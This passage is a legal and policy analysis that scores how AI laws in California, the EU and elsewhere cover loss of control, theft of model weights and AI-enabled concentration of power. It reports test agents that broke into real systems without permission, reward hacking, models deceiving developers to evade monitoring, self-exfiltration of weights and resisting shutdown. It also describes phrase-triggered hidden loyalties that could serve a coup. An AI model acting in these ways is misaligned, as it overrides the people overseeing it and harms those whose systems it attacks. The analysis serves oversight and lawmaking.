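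These are the right questions, but they are put to the agencies that buy AI systems rather than to the developers. An agency can check whether a chatbot stops when told to, but it can't inspect the training that produced the model, and its own short trial is unlikely to reveal deception that the developer missed. The agency can still refuse to buy the product, which gives a large government some influence over suppliers.

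### The regimes coded three ways

The table uses the same five-level scale as before. A question mark means that no finished search has settled the entry.

| Regime | Outcome | Cause | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 4 | 0 in SB 53 | 4, mainly for deceiving the developer or circumventing oversight |
| New York and Illinois | 4 from 1 January 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
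| EU | 3 if the text must name it, 4 on a functional reading | 3 or 4, likewise | 3 or 4, likewise |
| US federal government | 1 at most | ? | ? |
| UK | 2 | ? | 2 |
| New South Wales | 2 | ? | 2 |
| India | 3 at most | ? | ? |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 at most | ? | 3 at most |
| South Korea | 0 if the text must name it | 0, likewise | 0, likewise |

The US federal entry is based on the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommends investing in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs", as quoted by CSIS. The June 2026 executive order doesn't change the entry because it measures only cyber capabilities. The UK scores 2 because its AI Security Institute tests models and researches how to control them. New South Wales can't score higher than 2 because its questions, however demanding, bind its own agencies and not developers.

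Misalignment as a cause gets the least coverage. Only the European texts name it and assign a task to address it, and they do so in a voluntary code. It is largely correct to say that governments neglect misalignment in this sense. The claim that they neglect loss of control was a fair description of American law before SB 53, but it is wrong now.

### The summer of 2026 as a test of the texts

Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute each published accounts of agents that acted without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Constantin reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. In early September, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website.

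It's debatable how far these incidents count as misalignment. If an agent is assigned to hack a practice target and hacks a real one, it may have pursued an aim of its own or done its assigned job in the wrong place. OpenAI's own account somewhat supports the first reading. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, the company's report of 26 August described four kinds of misaligned behaviour, including excessive persistence and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). The commentary also cites safety experts as saying that the company's team noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let training continue. If so, there was a warning sign about two months before the disclosure.

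The next table shows which events a developer subject to both California's law and the EU Code would have to report under each.

| Event | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another firm and nobody is hurt | No report, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the Act describes | Within 5 days, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A model copies its own weights out of secure storage and nobody is hurt | The same | Within 5 days |
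| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring during ordinary work | Within 15 days, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No deadline, unless it leads to a serious incident |
| A model openly resists shutdown and nobody is hurt | No report | No deadline, though it may require a new assessment |
| A loss of control causes someone's death | Within 15 days | Within 10 days |

The Code covers the events that happened better than California's rule does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and its five-day reporting rule applies to a serious break-in at another company whether or not anyone was hurt. California's rule covers deception better, because the Code has signatories assess deception but sets no deadline for reporting it. Neither would clearly have required anyone to report the unusual communications in May. The Code comes closer, because a material change in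 a model's propensities is a reason for signatories to review their safety frameworks.

The comparison by Gomez and others, as Schwab and colleagues summarise it, also found no duty to report near misses, meaning events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. It found no way to escalate a case on the ground that the harm would be irreversible. These gaps are significant for loss of control, because stopping a model in time would be a near miss and failing to stop it could cause irreversible harm.

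Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act itself but that future incidents may not be. A difference between the Act and the Code gives some support to the second claim. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in therefore qualifies only if it causes one of those results. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, but only signatories have agreed to its terms.

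### Does the research exemption cover the escapes?

The larger dispute is whether the AI Act applied to these tests at all. The argument that it didn't relies on several provisions. Huxiu's commentary builds it from three definitions:

1. A general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.
2. A provider is someone who places a model on the market.
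3. Placing on the market means first making the model available for distribution or use in the EU.

If the company never released the model that escaped, the Act does not count it as a "model" or the company as its "provider", so the duties in Article 55 never began. MLex describes a separate exemption for research, testing and development of AI that is not yet on the market or in service, which supports the same conclusion. It also reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

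This separate exemption expressly excludes real-world testing, so the most obvious argument against applying it is that Hugging Face's systems were real. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. This seems to mean a planned trial, so a company whose model left a simulation by accident could argue that it had never conducted one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is persuasive as an account of the Act's purpose, but it leaves open which words bring the agent back within the law.

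A stronger reply, which the Commission gave to MLex, is that using a model internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their tests, might count as placing it on the market. Andrš (2026) similarly argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The Act gives this some support in Recital 97, which says the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights aren't affected. This implies that some internal uses do count. A model that writes code for a company's commercial products might be covered, but this is less clear for a model that only takes part in a hacking test.

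Another argument depends on the company's conduct, not on the status of the escaped model. Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this by referring to risks from development, and the Code's signatories agree to assess risks along the whole lifecycle. If a company later sells the model, then a company that failed to assess risks during development would have failed to assess a model that the Act clearly covers. The Code's definition of a model also includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a company couldn't easily treat the test version of a commercial model as a separate product. This argument seems the strongest of the three, but it doesn't apply to a model that the company never releases.

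California's SB 53 avoids most of this dispute because it applies before a model goes on the market. Huxiu's commentary points out that the main public disclosures are still not due until deployment, and that earlier stages are controlled indirectly, through internal-use assessments and, in Illinois, yearly audits. Even so, if the exemption applies, the supposedly lighter American law covers dangerous internal tests that the European law doesn't.

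### The European investigations

The Commission's inquiry has moved slowly. On 29 August, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information, which MLex reported went to more than 30 companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

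Stanciuc writes that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The decision on formal proceedings could be delayed until January. So far, a spokesperson has said only that the Commission has requested information and is assessing the replies.

Accounts differ on what the AI Office could do if it found a breach. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that the office can't keep models off the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. The Next Web describes broader powers, including evaluating models and restricting their access to the market. A company can also be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin. In the present cases, the Commission could therefore penalise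 obstruction without first proving that a test environment was inadequate. Scannell is more persuasive on effectiveness, since a model that Europe bans may still be available on the internet.

The Commission intends to decide case by case whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption as soon as possible, and says the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that break out of their tests.

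## Theft and leakage of model weights

A developer can stop a misbehaving agent by switching off the machines it runs on, but only while nobody else has a copy of the model's weights. A thief can run the copy without the filters that companies place between a model and its users, and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't delete or update the stolen copy, and may not notice the theft for months because the original file stays where it was.

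Developers can fix a model they host after release, but they cannot fix a stolen copy. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter in under three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Because Anthropic runs the model, it could apply the filter for every customer at once.

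### Recording theft separately from its consequences

A provision belongs in the column for weight theft only if it concerns accessing, copying, altering or moving the weights without authorisation. If an intelligence service steals a model's weights and later uses the model to black out a city, a coder must treat the theft and the attack as separate events. Rules on AI-driven attacks belong under cyberattacks, and entering them in both columns would overstate the regime's protection. For example, a duty to screen users' requests does not constrain a thief who has removed the screening.

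California's SB 53 links model theft to catastrophic risk. In the text that AGORA archives, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model. A large frontier developer therefore has to consider whether careless storage could foreseeably let a thief cause a disaster that meets the Act's other conditions.

SB 53's rules on model weights probably don't cover distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This copies some of the model's abilities but none of its weights, which SB 53 defines as numerical parameters in a frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' abilities in this way.

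### Duties to secure weights and report theft

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe and follow their practices for securing "unreleased model weights". "Unreleased" most naturally refers to the weights rather than to the model, so the duty should still apply after a company starts selling access to a model but keeps its weights private.

The Act's reporting rule is much weaker, because it covers a theft only once someone has been killed or injured. A company that discovers that a foreign agency has copied its best model has nothing to report under this rule until someone is hurt. Even then, the company would have to find out that the stolen copy was involved, and it can't monitor that copy. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger doesn't change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone isn't one.

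New York and Illinois also require security measures, according to CSIS. Both states borrowed heavily from California, so they probably share its gap on reporting. Illinois's annual audits could at least show whether a company has the defences it describes.

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found security measures in all of them except Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law, an omission it calls surprising. The proposal was advice to legislators, so it is poor evidence of how well Anthropic guards its own weights. Only three of the other eight frameworks are laws, those of California, New York and Illinois. The rest are a vetoed bill, two bills still under discussion and two sets of voluntary commitments.

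European law has a stronger basis for addressing this risk than for the others, because Article 55's duty of adequate cybersecurity also binds companies that haven't signed the Code. Recital 115 mentions leakage and theft.

Under the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories define a "Security Goal" stating which attackers their defences are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects. The Code also lists security measures, and a signatory that doesn't follow one must achieve the same objective another way.

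Suppose an engineer wants to sell a model's weights. Under the listed measures, the company would have checked the engineer's background and would review at least every six months who needs access. It would keep a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights. It would also encrypt the stored file, so a stolen disk would be useless without the key, and copying the file to an unmanaged device would trigger an alert.

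The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave through any interface with access to the weights. In an invented case, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. At one megabyte per second, copying it takes:

10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At 100 megabytes per second, copying the weights takes less than three hours. Limiting the transfer speed doesn't prevent theft, but it gives the security team time to notice. The same defences help against a model that tries to copy itself, which the Code explicitly treats as an insider threat.

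The Code's five-day reporting rule for serious cybersecurity breaches also covers the theft of weights. The table applies the five-level scale to both duties.

| Regime | Securing weights | Reporting a theft that has hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|
| California | 4, with no minimum standard | 0 in SB 53 |
| New York and Illinois | 4 from 1 January 2027 | Probably as in California |
| EU | 4 | 3, for signatories |
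| US federal government | 1, leaving export controls aside | ? |

The federal entry comes from the AI Action Plan, which warns, as CSIS quotes it, against technology being "misused or stolen by malicious actors".

### RAND's five security levels

Whether a defence is adequate depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, proposed a scale that ranks security by the strongest attack the developer's defences would probably stop.

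| Level | Attack that the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt |
| 2 | An opportunistic attempt by a professional hacker |
| 3 | An operation by a cybercrime syndicate, or theft by an insider |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state's cyber agency |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable of those agencies |

None of the laws compared here requires any of these levels. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a truthful account of level 1 defences and keeping to it. Signatories to the Code must tell the AI Office how far their security aligns with relevant standards or guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example but doesn't specify which level they must reach.

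The attackers that the Code names correspond most closely to level 3. It covers hostile states only if they count as "other expected threat actors", although a leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect attacks from them. Including them moves the developer's security goal towards level 4 or 5. The developer sets this goal itself, and the AI Office can challenge it only for being inadequate.

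A law that required level 5 for every model it covered could amount to a ban on those models, because RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach that level. A law could instead tie the required level to a model's capabilities. The Code partly follows this approach by letting signatories phase in their defences as a model becomes more capable, but it lets them choose the steps.

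### Export controls on weights

Export controls restrict whom a company may give its technology to, so they affect theft mainly through the conditions they attach to lawful transfers.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an export control on the weights of closed, dual-use AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An exception let companies based in the US and some allied countries export these weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the most advanced American weights could be stored abroad only under stringent security conditions. On paper, those conditions went further than SB 53, which lets each company choose its own defences.

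Companies never had to comply with the rule. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, Commerce announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* and the Harvard Law Review essay both describe this as a rescission, which it was in practice. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found on 12 May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce told the office that the text would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it had completed a formal repeal.

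GAO also concluded that the announcement was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warns that companies could still face enforcement, because the limitation period for violations is five years. A coder working in May 2026 would have recorded both a binding control with penalties and a policy of never applying it. This combination needs a note, because a score of 4 or 0 alone would be misleading.

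### The June 2026 directive on Mythos and Fable

A year after shelving the control on weights, Commerce applied export law to models that customers use over the internet. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

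Commerce relaxed the order in stages. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, dated 26 June, that exempted certain trusted partners from the order for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The controls could return, and Spencer Fane, another law firm, points out that Commerce's letter gives no criteria for reimposing them and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

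The legal basis was disputed from the start. Under the "deemed export" rule, according to Lawfare, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as exporting it to their home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. But a user who asks Fable a question receives an answer without ever seeing the weights.

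Commerce could reply that a rival could distil the model from enough of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay offers a good counterargument, which is that export rules don't treat giving someone object code, the form of a program that machines run, as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 found that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over such use. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

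Export law therefore provides a firmer basis for stopping a developer from sending weights abroad than for stopping foreigners from using a hosted model. The June order was also poorly suited to preventing theft, because it restricted whom Anthropic could serve but did not require any new security for the weights.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Stolen weights are of little use without chips to run them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign-linked companies. It applies if the company or its ultimate parent is based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the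 rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

The rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to run a stolen model for many users from a data centre in Malaysia. It would do little against a thief who already owned the chips or needed only a few. The bureau's announcement mentions chips and servers but not weights. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for chips, so anyone coding American law today would need to check whether the 2025 control on weights still applies.

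### When the developer publishes the weights

Some developers let anyone download their weights, so nobody needs to steal them. Like developers whose weights have been stolen, they can't monitor how people use the model, repair every copy or recall it.

The first argument for openness is independence from the supplier. On 12 June, Fable's customers lost a product overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. A downloaded model would have kept running. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internal workings without asking permission, and the EU Code accepts publishing the weights as one way to give outside evaluators access. Some supporters also see openness as a check on concentrated power.

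The case for limiting publication rests on the same permanence, because nobody can withdraw a model if someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with further training. Evo 2's developers left gaps in its knowledge of viruses as a safeguard, and researchers partly filled them this way. The AI agents behind the recent rise in attacks on British networks ran partly on cheap open models.

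Much of the disagreement is about how much a particular release adds to what people can already get. Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the single exploit in the report that had prompted the June directive. Every model it tried could, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. This supports the view that restricting one model achieves little when others can do the same. However, the test covered only one minor technique, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. The argument also doesn't apply to an ability that no available model has, because publishing the weights of a model with that ability would spread it.

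Neither the EU nor any of the three American states bans open weights. Under SB 53, making a model available for "modification" or "copying" counts as deploying it, so a large frontier developer must assess the risk and apply its framework before publishing weights. Its duty to describe how it secures the weights ends when it publishes them. One odd result is that the developer must report an injury to one person if a criminal caused it with a stolen model, but not if the criminal downloaded the model lawfully. In the second case, the rule on stolen weights doesn't apply, and the injury alone is too small to count as a catastrophe.

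Many open models are also too small for the state laws to cover. According to CSIS, an early version of New York's RAISE Act covered cheaper distilled models, probably because of DeepSeek's R1, but legislators removed that provision.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they carry systemic risk. The Code requires signatories' safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them by further training, taking into account how the model is released. This requirement is demanding for models with open weights. One safeguard the Code suggests is withholding the weights at first, which would let a developer see how people use a hosted version before an irreversible release.

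The Code also exempts a closed model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. The 2025 export rule had a similar exemption. This is sensible because few thieves would steal a model when they could download a better one. But the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better overall and the other is better at virology. The exemption also makes one company's duty depend on another's choices, since signatories no longer have to guard their closed models under the Code once another developer makes a stronger one available for download.

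## Concentration of power

Some supporters of open weights want to stop powerful AI from belonging to only a few people. Rules that require developers to guard against hackers, thieves and faulty models do little to prevent concentration of power, because that threat comes from a developer's own leaders or from a government with authority over them.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

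The usual starting point is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought. The paper argues that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy using future AI systems that are more capable than people across most kinds of work, including military and political work. It describes three routes to such a takeover.

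The first way AI could concentrate power is by replacing the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. A president who wants to cancel an election needs officials to draft the orders, police to close polling stations and soldiers to control the streets, and any of them may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. AI systems that did these jobs and obeyed only the president would do none of those things.

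Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unlawful order has to pass through 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of those people, that chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%.

Events in South Korea show how much people's reluctance to carry out orders can matter. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which voted within hours to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

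The second route is a hidden loyalty. Whoever controls a model's training could make it secretly serve someone other than its buyer. For example, the head of an AI company might have a few trusted engineers train a military model that passes every test but obeys the company head once it receives a certain phrase. If AI systems later help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

The third route is exclusive access to the strongest models. A few people in a company or government might have a model that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or weapons design. They could run thousands of copies before their opponents had anything comparable. This route wouldn't require the army to automate anything first.

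This is a forecast, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. A sceptic can reply that armies adopt technology slowly and will keep people in the most sensitive posts, and that rival companies are usually only months behind each other. Those are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is close, but weaker reasons to delay legislation, because a legislature can restrain a government much more easily before a takeover than after it.

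### Political power and market share

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions for power concentration to count as extreme. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, they must use it to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The power may be political, economic, military or epistemic, meaning control over what people know and believe.

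A large market share doesn't meet these conditions by itself. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Many organisations therefore depend on a few suppliers, but a court can still fine or break up a dominant supplier, as long as the supplier obeys the court. Conversely, an intelligence agency that built a model for its own use would have no market share, yet it could help to overthrow a government.

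Market power can lead to political power. If ministries, banks and power stations all relied on one company's models, the company might resist regulation by threatening to withdraw them. Market data therefore gives some warning of political danger, but a rule on market share is weak evidence that a legal regime covers the risk of a coup.

### What the AI rules name

Official lists of AI risks seldom mention concentration of power. Chin compares how American, Chinese and European documents classify risk. The Chinese document divides risks in the use of AI into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. One American document lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI instead of particular dangers, and the European Code lists four systemic risks. None of these documents uses concentration of power as a top-level heading, although "cognitive" risks could include some control over information.

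Schwab and colleagues found five risk-assessment provisions that name concentration of power in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. By comparison, 21 name risks to fundamental rights, 15 name risks to democracy or societal manipulation, and 11 name loss of control. These counts overlap because a provision can name several risks.

Even the five provisions may barely cover coups. Under the study's rules, a risk from market structure counts if general-purpose AI drives it, it could disrupt a sector with serious consequences for the real economy, and the text directs an identified actor to assess it. Examples include customers' inability to switch providers and dependence on a few model providers. Two provisions described in the study, both from a 2024 review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), meet this test and are probably among the five.

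The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024) identified more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. The CMA worried that these firms could restrict access to chips, data and expertise, and that some markets might "tip" to one provider or a few. It said it would monitor the partnerships closely and use its merger powers more. But because its remit is competition and consumer protection, its staff might notice a company becoming indispensable to the government, but it isn't their job to ask whether a minister had obtained a secretly loyal model.

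SB 53 doesn't name power concentration either, and its definition of catastrophic risk is poorly suited to it. A bloodless takeover wouldn't meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The clause on murder without meaningful human oversight wouldn't cover AI soldiers that killed people under close human direction.

Hidden loyalties are a partial exception, because the definition that AGORA reproduces includes a model that evades the control of its "developer or user". The drafters were probably thinking of runaway models, but the wording also covers a military model that secretly obeys the head of the company that developed it, because that model evades the army's control. The developer would have to address this if it could foreseeably contribute to mass casualties.

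### How far the European Code reaches

The Code's treatment is fuller than its four specified risks suggest. The text in *AI Act Documents* sets out how signatories find further systemic risks:

1. They compile a list of possible risks, drawing on examples that include concentration of power and risks to democratic processes.
2. They analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide whether it meets the Act's definition of a systemic risk.
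3. They carry out the Code's full assessment for each risk that they judge systemic.

A company that took concentration of power through all three steps would have to do the same work on it as on biological weapons. A coup also closely fits two of the features that the Code lists as contributing to a systemic risk, because a small number of actors can trigger it and the harm is hard to reverse.

However, a company can put the risk on its list at the first step and drop it at the second. The people making that decision may work for the executive whose conduct is in question. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework based on the Code. The framework lists concentration of power among the risks to review, next to economic security and non-human welfare. A company could copy that line without describing how its own leaders might misuse a model.

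Harmful manipulation, which signatories must always assess, covers some of the same risks. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) calls the wording abstract and argues that it should name concrete threats to elections. It also states that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under manipulation, but the wider list includes "democratic processes" as an example. Its main criticism still holds because neither passage specifies what a company should test.

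The AI Act gives some support for a broad reading, because Recital 110, as quoted in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), lists negative effects on democratic processes among its examples of systemic risk. A coder using the functional rule could therefore count some political misuse as covered by Article 55, although a recital can't create a duty by itself.

Several of the Code's other rules would make a takeover from inside a company harder. Its definition of insider threats includes senior management, so a company's defences for its model weights should also work against an executive who tries to copy them. The Code suggests reviewing training data for tampering, which might expose a hidden loyalty in a model. It also describes a management structure that companies can adopt, with an oversight committee and a risk officer who doesn't run research or products. None of this clearly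 stops an executive who has permission to use the model and whose board doesn't object.

### Exclusions for governments and defence

SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion would not cover a president who used a model to stay in office illegally. But the government's own lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful, and a court might not rule until much later. California also gave up less than it seems, because the US Constitution already prevents states from directly regulating federal operations.

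The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, a company that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army still has its duties under Article 55. The EU had little choice about the exclusion because its treaties leave national security to the member states. South Korea, which had no such constraint, also excluded systems developed and used solely for defence or national security.

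The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to describing the danger. Article 5 requires countries that join to take measures aimed at preventing the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. But Article 3 excludes national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. This condition offers some protection, but each government mostly judges for itself whether it has complied.

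Clauses like these leave a state's own misuse of AI uncovered, because a government that wanted to use AI to seize power would probably do it through the army and the intelligence services, whose work the clauses exclude. Officials usually make the initial decision about whether an activity concerns national security. Those involved in seizing power could therefore exempt their own systems from requirements to assess them, report incidents and answer a regulator's questions.

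Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published risk assessment of a weapon would help an enemy, and an ordinary AI regulator may lack both security clearance and military expertise. But these reasons don't justify having no outside oversight, because some parliamentary committees and courts already review secret intelligence work. Armed forces may also have their own rules. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, for example, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department wrote this policy for itself and can change it.

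### Protections in other law

Much of the law that restrains rulers is older than AI and never mentions it.

Constitutions limit terms of office, divide power between institutions and let courts strike down unlawful orders, whatever tools the government uses. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 also restricts the use of the army as a police force. These legal limits are the strongest protection available, but courts depend on officials who are willing to carry out their judgments. If AI systems loyal to a president did the work of those officials, the constitution could remain legally in force but have little effect.

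Surveillance bans make it harder for a government to find and track its opponents. Schwab and colleagues count twelve prohibitions on surveillance, eight of them in the EU's AI Act. These restrict the scraping of facial images, the use of biometric data to infer people's political opinions, and live facial recognition in public. Another three provisions in the study limit replacing judges with AI, which helps keep people in posts where they can refuse to cooperate. The European bans are binding law, but most are conditional, and the national security exclusion also applies to them.

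Competition law can block a merger or penalise a company that abuses its dominance. Competition authorities, including the CMA and its two American counterparts, warned in a joint statement that a few firms could control the essential inputs for AI, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models*. But the CMA noted that some partnerships fall outside merger rules, and that some firms may have designed them to do so. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for a merger investigation. Competition law would also be of little use against a government that built its own models.

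A state can use procurement rules to check the AI systems it buys. Japan's 2026 guideline on generative AI, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, uses check sheets to impose testing requirements on suppliers. Agencies verify a system before release and again after a major model update. A test for hidden loyalties would fit easily into that process. The guideline is weaker against misuse by the government itself, because public bodies report incidents only to another part of the same state.

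A supplier can also use its contract to limit what the government does with a model. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits on military use of the company's models a "warning shot". Such a limit is useful only while the company is willing to enforce it and the government can't easily get the same abilities elsewhere.

Whistleblower protection helps with secret plans, which usually need several people to stay silent. SB 53 protects certain employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation of the Act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who discovered a hidden loyalty might therefore have to show a link to mass casualties or huge property damage. AGORA's text allows the attorney general to pass such reports to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government. That is sensible if a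 company is planning the takeover, but sending the report to the federal government would be dangerous if federal officials were involved.

The Code is broader on whistleblowers, because it covers people who give the authorities information about any systemic risk. But it lists the absence of retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

| Route to power | Closest protection | Main gap |
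|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | Constitutional limits | People have to enforce them |
| Hidden loyalties | SB 53's clause on evading a user's control; the Code's suggested checks on training data | SB 53 applies only to very large harms, and neither text requires a test for loyalties |
| Exclusive access | Competition law | It doesn't cover a state's own models and aims to protect markets |

On the five-level scale, California scores 0 for political power concentration if the text must name the risk. New York and Illinois should score the same when their laws take effect, since they copied California's definition. The EU scores a weak 3 for signatories of the Code, because a company can drop the risk after a first analysis. The UK's 2 covers only market power, and the fit is loose because the CMA examines markets rather than models. All of these scores are based on companies' duties or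 on monitoring of companies, so even the EU's score measures almost nothing about misuse by a government.

Most AI law does not address the risk of concentrated power, though older laws do. The older protections are strong against a conventional takeover, but most of them rely on people whom AI could replace.

### Could strict safety rules concentrate power?

Some critics argue that safety rules would concentrate power further. Testing and security cost money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. If a government licensed frontier models, officials could favour a loyal company or shut down one that supported the opposition. Strict security would also keep the strongest models in a few hands. In the extreme case, a single national project would put all the best systems under one chain of command.

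Recent events partly support the argument. The National Security Agency had access to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic restricted its release, and the executive order of June 2026 lets developers give a few officials early access to other models with strong hacking abilities. The order is defensive, but the framework behind it remains unpublished.

How a rule affects the concentration of power depends on the type of rule. SB 53 gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and it spares smaller developers its most expensive duties. A requirement to publish a safety framework spreads information that would otherwise stay inside the company. The European Code goes further by having signatories give independent evaluators access to their most capable models on the market, including, with some exceptions, the versions with the fewest safeguards. This helps outsiders understand what the company's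 leaders can do with those models, but it doesn't cover models the company keeps for itself.

Leaving companies unregulated wouldn't prevent concentration either, because a few firms already control most of the chips and computing capacity without any licensing. The critics are most persuasive about licences and secret government access, which give a few officials discretion over everyone else, and much less persuasive about disclosure, independent audits and whistleblower protection.

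### Proposals to close the gap

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to adopt rules against helping anyone seize power, and to have their models audited for secret loyalties. Independent experts would examine the training data, the records of who changed the model, and the model's internal workings. They would also test its behaviour in situations where a hidden loyalty might appear.

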